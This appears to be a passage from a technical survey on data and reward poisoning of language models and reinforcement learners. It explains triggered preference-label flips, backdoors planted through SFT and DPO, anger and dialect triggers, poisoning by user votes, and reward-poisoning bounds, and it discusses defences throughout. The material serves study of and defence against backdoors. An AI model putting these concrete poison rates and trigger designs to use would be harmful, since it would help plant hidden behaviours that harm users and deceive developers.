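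A reward model gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer, and training makes the recorded choices likely:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The annotator preferred $y^+$ and rejected $y^-$. Suppose that honest annotators would always prefer one kind of answer to another, and an attacker flips a share $p$ of these pairs. If the model puts a gap of $\Delta$ between the two scores, the average loss is $-(1-p)\log\sigma(\Delta) - p\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)$, which is zero at

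$$\Delta = \log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The fitted gap is 2.2 with 10% of the labels flipped, 0.85 with 30%, and zero with 50%. The model scores the worse answer higher only when more than half the labels are flipped, so flipping labels at random is an inefficient attack. Flipping every pair whose prompt contains a trigger is much more effective. The reward model can learn a separate gap for those prompts, where $p$ is 1, and no clean pair contains the trigger to offset the flips. In a dataset of 40,000 pairs, 200 such flips are a poison rate of 0.5%.

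The reinforcement learning that follows, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), weighs this reward against the penalty for drifting from the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving them. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the policy that solves this problem exactly satisfies

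$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(b\mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

The final odds are the starting odds times a factor that depends on the reward gap. With a gap of 0.85 in favour of a harmful answer and $\beta = 0.3$, the factor is about 17. If the SFT model's odds are 1,000 to 1 against the harmful answer, they become about 60 to 1 against, while odds of 10 to 1 against become 1.7 to 1 in favour. A corrupted reward therefore helps an attacker most when SFT has already made the behaviour fairly likely. In practice, PPO strengthens this dependence because it can only reinforce answers that the model produces during training.

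DPO uses the same relation in reverse. The developer reads an implied reward off the policy itself, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and puts it into the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of DPO. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with each measured against the reference. Training on a flipped pair therefore directly raises the bad answer's probability relative to the good one's, even if the model would never have written the bad answer itself.

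### Planted examples in instruction tuning

Wan, Wallace and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) that an attacker needs few SFT examples. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025), Wan and colleagues scattered about 100 poisoned examples across many tasks, and the fine-tuned model then failed on inputs that contained a well-known politician's name. In the fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues, described earlier, the attack also needed a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the data.

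The trigger can be a way of writing instead of a name. Abbas and colleagues paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic replies and added them to a public instruction dataset. At a poison rate of 1%, or about 40 poisoned examples added to 4,000 clean ones, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model became markedly more toxic when users wrote in that dialect, while its replies to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little. A developer who tests only in standard English would miss this, and the people affected would set off the trigger just by writing normally.

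### Reversing a reward model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, carried out the triggered-flip attack on a real preference dataset of about 42,500 pairs of answers, in which annotators had marked the more harmless answer. Their attacker is one of those annotators, who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. The attacker wants a model that obeys any harmful request containing the word and refuses other harmful requests.

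The reward model was easy to poison. A clean 7-billion-parameter model agreed with the original annotators on 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Flipping 212 labels, 0.5% of the data, cut agreement on triggered pairs to 42.5% without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs. At 5% poison, agreement on triggered pairs fell to 28.2%, close to the 27% that would result from reversing all of the clean model's choices, so raising the rate to 10% lowered it only to 27.2%.

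The language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. The backdoor emerged after PPO only when about 5% of the pairs, or some 2,100, were poisoned, in both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. A rate of 3% was enough if PPO ran for two epochs instead of one, though the backdoor was weaker, or if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, though the backdoor then generalised poorly to other topics. An attacker who corrupts the reward model cannot choose what the language model writes during PPO, which helps explain why corrupting the language model took about ten times as much poison.

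Rando and Tramèr call a poisoning rate of 5% possibly impractical. They also make assumptions that favour the attacker, namely that a single annotator writes each prompt and ranks its answers, that nobody checks the labels, and that the developer reuses the poisoned prompts in PPO. However, harmful prompts are normal in a dataset meant to teach harmlessness, so they would not alert anyone.

An attacker with a narrower aim may need less poisoned data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) made models mention a chosen entity favourably or unfavourably by adding poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of the original dataset. They also point out that developers often train the reward model on public preference data and use the preferred answers from the same data as SFT examples. A single poisoned dataset can therefore affect both stages.

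### Choosing which labels to flip

Random flips waste most of an attacker's budget, and Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how to choose better ones. In the toy spam filter, the gradient was $p - y$, so changing a label from 1 to 0 moved the gradient by exactly 1 whatever the model currently predicted. The same thing happens in DPO if the policy is log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of each answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for the prompt. Flipping the label of pair $i$ then shifts the gradient by

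$$v_i = o_i\,\beta\,\big(\psi(x,a) - \psi(x,a')\big)$$

where $\psi$ gives the features of the two answers $a$ and $a'$, and $o_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which one the annotator preferred. The shift does not depend on how far training has got, so an attacker can compute it once for every pair.

To make training end at a target policy, the attacker needs the total gradient to be zero there. If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the target, the attacker must find a set of pairs whose flipped labels shift the gradient by a total of $-g^\dagger$. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general, but the team adapts two approximate methods, one from lattice mathematics and one that picks pairs greedily. Any attack needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips, because the features have length at most 1 and each flip can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$. With $\beta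 = 0.1$ and a target gradient of length 10, that is at least 50 flips.

The bound also suggests that an attacker needs more flips as the dataset grows if the target policy contradicts the data everywhere. The loss is a sum over pairs, so $g^\dagger$ for such a target grows with the number of pairs, and so does the minimum number of flips. A target that differs only on a rare topic is contradicted by few clean pairs.

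The theory describes a simplified learner, and Yang and colleagues tested it on synthetic data and on features built from a public preference dataset. In a neural network, the shift generally changes during training, and an attacker would also need to know the whole dataset. The theory may be more useful to defenders, who know their dataset and could use the bound to find behaviours that only a few flips would change.

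### Triggers that work in new wording

A fixed trigger word is easy to search for and rarely turns up by chance. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead made anger the trigger, so that the model would help with a violent request whenever the user sounded angry. They had GPT-4.1 write over 5,000 angry sentences, grouped them by their representation inside a language model, and took the most central sentence from each group. They then attached these sentences to violent prompts and flipped the preference labels.

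The test prompts used angry sentences the model had not seen in training. After DPO training with 1% of the preference data poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of these prompts, compared with 62.4% when the poison used randomly chosen angry sentences. With 10% poisoned, the figures were 85.6% and 63.4%.

A model poisoned with one rare word scored 47.8% on the same test, and the model with the anger backdoor gave harmful answers to 23.7% of ordinary inputs. The models seem not to have been very safe to begin with, so the backdoor probably accounts for much less than the full 71.7%. The anger trigger still has a large advantage over a fixed word, and a developer cannot find it by searching for a repeated string.

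### Poison that honest annotators approve

In the attacks described so far, the attacker controlled the labels. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that works without that control, aimed at image generators, which are also trained on human preferences. The attacker submits pairs of pictures for honest annotators to compare. One picture looks good and fits the prompt, but the attacker has changed its pixels slightly so that its features nearly match those of a picture of a different concept, as in *Poison Frogs*. The other picture is visibly worse. Annotators pick the better one, and the reward model learns to favour the hidden concept.

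In one test, the prompt mentioned a chief executive and the hidden concept was baldness. With 2% of the preference pairs poisoned, DPO raised the share of bald executives drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 9.38% to 92.19%. Reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model raised it to 64.84%. Across six such goals, two image generators and both training methods, the attack clearly failed only when it tried to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in anime style. The clean model had drawn none in 256 images, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reinforce and raised the rate to just 1.95%. DPO, which trains directly on the supplied pictures, did better, as expected, reaching 15.62%.

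The attacker must know which image encoder the developer uses, which is plausible when the encoder is public, and must be able to submit pictures for annotation. Nobody has shown an equally invisible version for text, where an attacker cannot make changes too small to see.

### Two weak attacks that work together

Most studies poison only one training stage. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned several with the same trigger, an ordinary-sounding sentence at the end of a harmful request. They used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and measured the share of held-out triggered requests that each model obeyed.

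After SFT with 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples replaced by harmful answers, the models obeyed over 90% of triggered requests and almost none without the trigger. Clean DPO or clean PPO then reduced the success rate to nearly zero in every model. Duan and colleagues saw a similar decline in an image generator after clean reinforcement learning.

However, the poison remained. The next table shows results for the smallest model after SFT followed by DPO. The item counts come from the study's percentages and the size of the preference dataset, the same one Rando and Tramèr used.

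| Poisoned SFT examples | Flipped DPO pairs | Total items | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 180 (4%) | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | About 640 (1.5%) | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | About 850 (2%) | 850 | 100% |
| 23 (0.5%) | About 425 (1%) | 450 | 100% |
| 90 (2%) | About 215 (0.5%) | 305 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two contributions additive because poison at either stage raises the final rate, but the term is a little loose, since SFT poison adds nothing when DPO is clean. They also compare budgets by adding the two percentages, which makes the attacks in the second and fourth rows equal. But the preference dataset is more than nine times as large as the refusal set, so splitting the budget reduced the number of poisoned items by about 190. The attack in the last row, which they describe as having a greater budget, used the fewest poisoned items of the attacks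 that had any success.

With a reward model and PPO, flipping 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect after clean SFT, and poisoning the SFT data had almost no effect when the reward model was clean. Combining the two attacks produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. With a poisoned reward model, even 23 poisoned SFT examples made Llama's triggered answers clearly more harmful. The 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted the combined attack even with 10% of the preference pairs flipped.

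The odds formula offers an explanation. Clean preference training multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by a small factor, which can outweigh the increase from SFT without erasing it. If later poisoning raises the odds instead, it builds on that increase. Without the increase from SFT, the model hardly ever writes a harmful answer during PPO, so the corrupted reward has almost none to reinforce. Some of the difference between DPO and PPO may arise because the experiments updated all the weights in DPO but only a small added set in PPO.

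Rando and Tramèr's attack survived PPO at the same 5% poisoning rate, but their main experiments also used the poisoned preferred answers for SFT, which in effect poisoned both stages. Dutta and colleagues did the same, and their backdoor survived PPO with just 1% of the data poisoned. Rando and Tramèr report that their attack also works after clean SFT, which conflicts with the result above. The two studies used different models, SFT data and measures of harm.

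Sanderson and colleagues also found limits to the threat in two further tests. When separate attackers used different triggers in SFT and DPO, their attacks reinforced each other very little, and the later trigger dominated when a prompt contained both. In a pipeline of SFT, DPO and PPO, a clean DPO stage largely suppressed the SFT backdoor, and a poisoned reward model afterwards did not restore it, but poison introduced in the DPO stage persisted into PPO.

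A developer who reviews security one stage at a time could miss this attack even if each review is done well. For example, the SFT team plants a test backdoor, sees it vanish after clean preference training, and concludes that preference training protects the product. The preference team flips 5% of its labels after clean SFT, sees no effect after PPO, and concludes that the labels are low-risk. Both results are correct, but each depends on the other team's data being clean. A better test would plant the same trigger in several stages at once and measure its effect on the final model.

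The attacker needs the same trigger in both the SFT and preference datasets. This is easiest for a vendor that supplies both, or for someone who poisons a public dataset that the developer uses twice. Buying SFT answers and preference labels from separate suppliers would make the attack harder to coordinate. A developer who finds poison in the SFT data should retrain from before that stage rather than trust clean preference training to have removed it. A final RLVR stage would add no preference labels to poison, but program-checked rewards have their own weaknesses, which a later section covers.

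### Votes from ordinary users

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines an attack by an anonymous user who, unlike annotators and vendors, has no contract, and who has only a chat window and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Such a user cannot write the answers that go into training but can steer them. The user prompts the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the answer whenever the model picks the false one.

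The random choice matters because there would be nothing to upvote if the model never gave the false answer, and an upvote would teach it little if it always did. When asked this way, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 47%.

The team simulated the training step on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter open model, mostly with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs. In the standard runs, 200 of 2,000 feedback items were malicious. They first tried to make the model believe in an invented animal. When it had to choose between two statements, it picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The rate was still 73% with 100 malicious items among 10,000 clean ones, so the number of malicious items again mattered more than their share.

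A forced choice between two statements is much easier to influence than a free answer. When asked open questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the model still answered from its earlier training, even when 40% of the 5,000 feedback items were malicious. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious items out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce. After the standard 200 items, 60% of the model's programs skipped the check that a server is genuine. This is probably because the model could already write such code and the feedback only had to make it more likely to do so, whereas the false facts contradicted what it had learned.

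The attack was also far weaker with DPO, with reported effects of 11% for forced choices and 5% for open answers. Hillel and colleagues describe these as comparable to the KTO results, but their own figures hardly support that. The simulation also assumes that the developer trains on unfiltered votes and lets one user supply a tenth of the data. There is therefore fairly good evidence that votes can push a model towards bad habits it already has, but weak evidence that a few hundred votes can teach it new facts.

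### Defences for preference data

The most familiar precaution is to have several people label each pair. Suppose 5% of annotators are malicious, and the developer assigns three at random to each pair and uses the majority label. The chance that at least two of the three are malicious is $3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3$, or about 0.7%. Majority voting therefore removes most of the attacker's direct control, but it triples the cost of labeling.

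Majority voting protects less well when honest annotators disagree. If honest annotators choose the worse answer 25% of the time, a majority of three honest annotators does so for 16% of pairs. With one attacker among the three, the figure rises to 44%, because a single honest mistake is then enough. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted reward gap between the better and worse answers on those pairs shrinks from 1.7 to 0.25. One attacker per pair could therefore weaken the reward model's preference for the better answer on triggered prompts but not reverse it. The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, which may be false if they all work for the same vendor.

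Adding annotators does not help against poisoned examples that honest people approve. In a small test by Duan and colleagues with 120 poisoned pairs of pictures, individual annotators chose the poisoned picture 78–89% of the time, and voting among three annotators raised that to 92%. When asked to look for anomalies, annotators flagged fewer than 1% of the poisoned pictures. The best of six statistical filters caught only 6.4% of the poisoned pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones.

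When training on user feedback, a developer can limit how many votes it uses from each account. At five votes per account, the 200 votes in the standard attack would take 40 accounts instead of one. The limit should be an absolute number because the number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. Fake accounts are cheap, so ideally the developer would also limit the number of votes on each topic. The developer could also ignore votes on answers that mostly repeat text from the user's own prompt, which would catch the simplest form of the attack. Hillel and colleagues did not test either measure.

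A reward model ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for instance by taking the median. Whether this helps depends on how the developer divides the training data among the models. If 212 triggered flips are spread at random over five equal parts, each part still has a poison rate of 0.5%, and all five models may learn the same reversal. If each annotator's work all goes into one part, a lone attacker can corrupt only one model, and the median stays within the range of the other four models' scores. This is partition aggregation with the data divided by annotator instead of by item. It loses accuracy in the same way, and it does not protect DPO.

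Robust losses allow for some wrong labels, but they suit careless annotators better than malicious ones. One simple version treats every label as having a 10% chance of being wrong, which amounts to training on 90% of the original label and 10% of its opposite. The fitted gap then stops at $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ on clean pairs where everyone agrees, and at −2.2 on triggered pairs that the attacker has flipped every time, so the loss shrinks the reversal without removing it. Duan and colleagues make the same objection to regularisation in general, which reduces the size of the poisoned signal while the loss still fits its direction.

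A developer can also look inside the reward model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They compared how strongly each feature responded to preferred and rejected answers, had GPT-4o judge which features concerned safety, and kept 32 of them. They then used these features to score every preference pair. A high score means the preferred answer looks much safer than the rejected one.

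Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised a 1-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons from 92.3% to 94.2%, while removing 4% at random gave 93.0%. That test used ordinary data with ordinary mistakes. The method should probably work on the attack by Rando and Tramèr too, because a flipped pair marks a harmful answer as preferred and should score very low. It would probably miss false facts or the hidden concepts in pictures, which involve no safety feature. A sparse autoencoder trained on a poisoned reward model might also have the same blind spots as that model.

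An attacker can use the same scores to choose which labels to flip. When Shi and colleagues flipped the labels on the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores, safety accuracy dropped to 83.1%, whereas flipping a random 0.5% did no harm. Flipping the top 5% lowered it to 71.8%, but accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons stayed above 91%, so a developer who tested only general quality would not notice the damage. The reward model's safety accuracy depends most on these high-scoring pairs, so a developer who can afford a second annotator for only a few thousand pairs should probably start with them.

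## Altered rewards in reinforcement learning

Someone who controls a click counter, a simulator or a logging service can change the scores directly, whereas a dishonest annotator can only influence a reward model, and the error may not reach the scores. Researchers have studied this attack most thoroughly for Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards.

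### How far altered rewards can move the learned values

After each step, the learner has received a reward $r$ and reached a new state $s'$. It moves the entry part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the reward turns this update into

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \delta + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

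where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The change spreads to other entries too, because states that lead to $s$ use its values when they look one step ahead.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker change each reward by at most $\Delta$ and asked how large $\Delta$ must be to impose a target policy. Adding $\Delta$ at every step raises every return by $\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \dots = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$, and no other attack can raise it further. In the long run, every learned value therefore stays within that distance of the true value $Q^*$:

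$$|Q(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)| \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

To change the learner's mind, the attacker has to close the gap between the true values of the best action and the target action. At most, the attacker can lower one value and raise the other by $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ each. If $g$ is the largest such gap in any state the attacker cares about, the attack must fail when

$$\Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

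The learner might still choose the wrong action in states with smaller gaps. To guarantee the right action in every state, $g$ has to be the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state.

Zhang and colleagues also constructed an attack that is sure to work for large enough $\Delta$. They raise the value of each target action by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$, lower the values of its rivals by the same amount, and calculate which rewards would produce those values. This never changes a reward by more than $\Delta$, and it puts the target action on top whenever

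$$\Delta > \frac{(1+\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

Both results assume a finite table, a learner that keeps trying every action in every state, and a learning rate that shrinks over time.

### An example with two actions

Suppose there is one state, where action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0.5, and the attacker wants the learner to choose B. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing A returns $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Choosing B once and A from then on returns $0.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.5$, so the gap between the two returns is 0.5. The attack must fail if $\Delta$ is below $0.1 \times 0.5/2 = 0.025$, and it can certainly succeed if $\Delta$ is above $1.9 \times 0.5/2 = 0.475$.

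Direct calculation shows that the attacker needs much less than 0.475. Both actions lead back to the same state, so the learner ends up preferring the one with the higher immediate reward. If the attacker subtracts $\Delta$ from A's reward and adds it to B's, the attack works when $0.5 + \Delta > 1 - \Delta$, so any $\Delta$ above 0.25 is enough. The table shows the rewards under this attack and two others.

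| Attack | Reward for A | Reward for B | Learned value of A | Learned value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Subtract 0.26 from A, add 0.26 to B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 7.58 | 7.60 |
| Construction by Zhang and colleagues, $\Delta = 0.5$ | 0.95 | 0.976 | 9.74 | 9.76 |
| Subtract 0.51 from A only | 0.49 | 0.5 | 4.99 | 5 |

The general construction keeps the learned values close to the original ones, so it has to give action B a reward of almost 1. The simpler attack lets both values fall. No constant change smaller than 0.25 works, but the theorems do not rule out an attack that varies over time with changes between 0.025 and 0.25.

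The attack in the last row makes the largest single change but the smallest total change over a long run, because it alters no rewards when the learner chooses B. Suppose the learner has switched to B but still tries A on 5% of steps. Over 10,000 steps, this attack alters 500 rewards by 0.51 each, a total of 255. The attack in the second row alters every reward by 0.26, a total of 2,600.

### Attackers who watch the learner

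All these attacks are fixed, meaning that the change to the reward depends only on what happens in the environment. A fixed attack can be extremely slow if the learner rarely visits the states that matter. Zhang and colleagues use a chain of five states with a goal at the right end, where the attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall at the left end. Their attack leaves the values in other states unchanged, so the learner still heads right. If it moves left on only 5% of steps, it takes roughly 20 times longer to reach the wall for each state added to the chain.

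An adaptive attacker also reads the learner's table of action values. At each step, it calculates the reward change that will give the desired action the highest value after one update. It first steers the learner to the most distant target state, makes the learner prefer the desired action there, and then moves on to the next most distant. In grid-like environments, the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided there are few target states. Each additional target state can multiply part of the bound on the number of steps by the number of actions divided by the exploration rate, which is 20 for two actions and a rate of 10%.

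On the five-state chain, the learner's policy differed from the one the attacker wanted for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps under the fixed attack and about 30 under the adaptive attack. This comparison favors the adaptive attack, which could change rewards by up to 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal, while the fixed attack could change them by at most 0.2. When both had a limit of 2, on chains of 3 to 12 states, the number of steps with an unwanted policy still grew roughly exponentially with the number of states for the best fixed attack and linearly for the adaptive attacks. With a limit of 0.1, watching the learner gave the attacker no advantage.

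The attacks succeeded even at 0.1, although the guarantee for this chain starts at 0.132. The lower threshold, below which attacks must fail, was 0.0069. A designer relying on these formulas could therefore rule out only very small changes.

### The cheapest change to rewards or transitions

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha and colleagues asked for the smallest change to an environment that makes a target policy optimal by some margin $m$. Their learner maximises its average reward per step, $\rho$. The attacker solves

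$$\min_{\hat R}\; \|\hat R - R\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \rho(\pi_\dagger, \hat R) \ge \rho(\pi, \hat R) + m \;\text{ for every other policy } \pi$$

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are over a million policies besides the target. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only those that differ from the target in a single state, of which there are 30 here. The problem is then a convex program, which always has a solution and which standard software solves efficiently.

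The required change in reward depends on how much each deviation would raise the learner's average reward and how often the learner could make it. Suppose a deviation in one state raises the average reward by 0.02, and the learner would spend 10% of its time in that state. With a margin of 0.01, cutting the reward for the deviation by $(0.02 + 0.01)/0.1 = 0.3$ is enough.

Sometimes an attacker can change the transitions, which determine the state that follows an action, more easily than the rewards. In inventory management, for example, supply and demand determine the next state, and somebody who places fake orders can influence both. Planning this attack is harder because changing the transitions also changes how often the learner visits each state. The attack may also be impossible. In the two-action example there is only one state, so no change to the transitions could make B the better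 choice.

The same approach works against a learner that is still exploring. The attacker supplies feedback from the altered environment and needs to know only that the learner makes fewer mistakes over time, not which algorithm it uses.

An attacker can change each reward separately when rewards are stored in a table, but many learners describe actions by shared features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues studied the case where rewards and transitions are linear in those features. Suppose the target action's features are exactly halfway between those of two other actions. Its value is then always the average of theirs, so no altered linear reward function can make it better than both. They derived a convex program that tests for such obstacles. If it finds no positive gap in favour of the target policy, the total change the attacker makes to rewards must grow in proportion to the length of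 training, even against a learner with no special defences.

To try the test on more realistic tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained networks to produce linear features for three simulated control problems. The features differ from run to run, so the same task can test as vulnerable or robust. In 100 cases of each kind per task, the attack reached its goal in 97–100% of those that tested as vulnerable and failed in 88–93% of those that tested as robust. The researchers warn that the theory might not hold for the original tasks, which are not linear. A developer could use the test to compare feature sets, but would have to test separately for each target policy.

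### Attacks on deep learners

A robot with continuous joint angles has too many states for a table, and an outsider would not know its learning algorithm. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a very simple rule still works. The attacker subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the learner's action and the target action:

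$$\hat r = r - \Delta \cdot d\big(a, \pi_\dagger(s)\big)$$

The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1. For a choice among separate actions, it is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other, as in the last row of the example's table. For continuous actions, a penalty proportional to the distance did better than a flat penalty applied outside a small neighbourhood of the target, probably because the proportional penalty shrinks with every step towards the target.

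They tested the rule on MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill, and HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. With a large enough total budget, the learners mostly took actions close to the target actions. The effect outlasted the attack because a learner that has learned to avoid an action seldom tries it again, so it takes a long time to learn that the penalty has gone. Very small penalties had almost no effect, which fits a threshold.

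The attack as a whole is less "black-box" than its rule, because Xu and Singh obtained their more skilful target policies by training in the same environments, and a real attacker would need a way to get such a policy. A developer who plotted the raw rewards would also have noticed the changes, which could reach 3 points per step in MountainCar, where the learner ordinarily loses 1 point per step.

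### Stored data and live learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed log instead of acting for itself. This suits settings such as hospitals, where a learner can't experiment on patients. An attacker who targets the log can plan with all the data in view, as in supervised learning. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites stored rewards so that good behaviour in the log looks bad and bad behaviour looks good.

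If the attacker altered rewards in a log, the developer can repair the damage by restoring the original rewards from a backup and retraining. After a live attack, the learner also has to collect new data, as in the warehouse example.

An attacker who alters the log after the data has been collected can choose individual steps to change. Interfering during collection lets an attacker change a whole trajectory, meaning one complete attempt, by altering its beginning. Defences therefore measure the first kind of attack by the number of poisoned steps and the second by the number of poisoned trajectories.

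### Wide gaps and reward clipping

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions are much better than bad ones. This raises the threshold for an attack, but not by much. In the two-action example, doubling the gap raises the threshold from 0.025 to 0.05. Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise it tenfold, but this only helps against an attacker who can change rewards by at most a fixed number of points. If the attacker can change rewards by a fixed percentage, the possible changes also become ten times larger.

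*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a more general result for learners that adjust a policy directly. The bound on these learners' losses under corruption also shrinks as the smallest gap widens, but one of its main terms grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so 100 states contribute a factor of 100 million.

Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a known range with the nearest value inside it. If 1% of rewards are $-1{,}000{,}000$, they lower the average by about 10,000. After clipping to the range from 0 to 1, they can lower it by at most 0.01. Clipping takes little computation and works with any learner, but it stops only crude attacks. It would not change the rewards of 0.74 and 0.76 in the example, which are well within the normal range.

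### Planning for the worst case

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who changes the rewards only as much as needed to make the target policy outperform every alternative by at least a margin $m$. Any alternative that trails by exactly $m$ is therefore suspicious, because the attacker may have had to lower its score. The defense uses this clue to work out what the true rewards might have been.

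In the two-action example with a margin of 0.1, the cheapest attack changes both rewards by 0.3, to 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B. A defender who knows the margin sees that A loses by exactly 0.1. The true rewards could then be any pair $0.7 + x$ and $0.8 - x$ with $x \ge 0$. If the defender chooses A with probability $p$, the true average reward is

$$0.8 - 0.1p + x(2p - 1)$$

For $p$ below one half, a large $x$ makes this arbitrarily bad. For $p$ of at least one half, the worst case is $x = 0$, and the best choice is $p = 0.5$. The defender then earns 0.75 per step on the true rewards, compared with 0.5 for the attacker's policy and 1 for the best policy.

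In general, the defence considers only policies that could not do worse if the suspicious alternatives were really better, and picks the one that scores highest under the poisoned rewards. This guarantees that the policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards, so the defender can calculate a minimum for the true score without seeing the true rewards. In a chain of four states, the defence's policy scored 0.03 on the true rewards, compared with −0.42 for the attacker's policy and 0.34 for the best policy.

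The guarantee depends on the attacker making the smallest change that works. Suppose the attacker changes both rewards by 0.35 instead of 0.3. Action A now loses by 0.2, and a defender who expects a margin of 0.1 treats the rewards as genuine and chooses B. If the defender knows only an upper limit on the margin, the attacker has to exceed that limit to have the same effect. Banihashem and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the transitions, that the attacker has not altered them, and that there are finitely many states, all of which the learner keeps visiting. The defence also reduces reward when nobody attacks. If the rewards really were 0.7 and 0.8, mixing the two actions would earn 0.05 less per step than choosing B.

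### Learning when some rewards are false

Research on corruption-robust learning assumes a limit on how often the attacker can change a reward, not on how much. In the usual model, each reward has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being replaced by any number the attacker chooses. Ordinary methods have no protection against this. An attacker who corrupts 1% of rewards can lower the average reward by 1 by making each corrupted reward 100 too low. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity, 2025) proves that an attacker can make temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate how good a policy is, arrive at any values.

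Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, repair Q-learning by not trusting any single reward. Their learner keeps every reward it has seen for each pair of state and action. It uses half of them to find cut-off points for extreme values and averages the other half within those limits. If the result is still implausibly large, the learner replaces it with zero. The final error shrinks with more data, except for a remainder proportional to

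$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\sigma$ limits the ordinary noise in the rewards. The size of the false rewards does not matter.

Maity and Mitra also prove that no learner can reduce this remainder by more than a constant factor. Genuine rewards might include a rare prize of size $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ that appears with probability $\varepsilon$. This prize stays within the noise limit and adds $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to the average. An attacker can insert fake prizes of the same size and frequency, so the learner cannot tell whether to count the prizes it sees.

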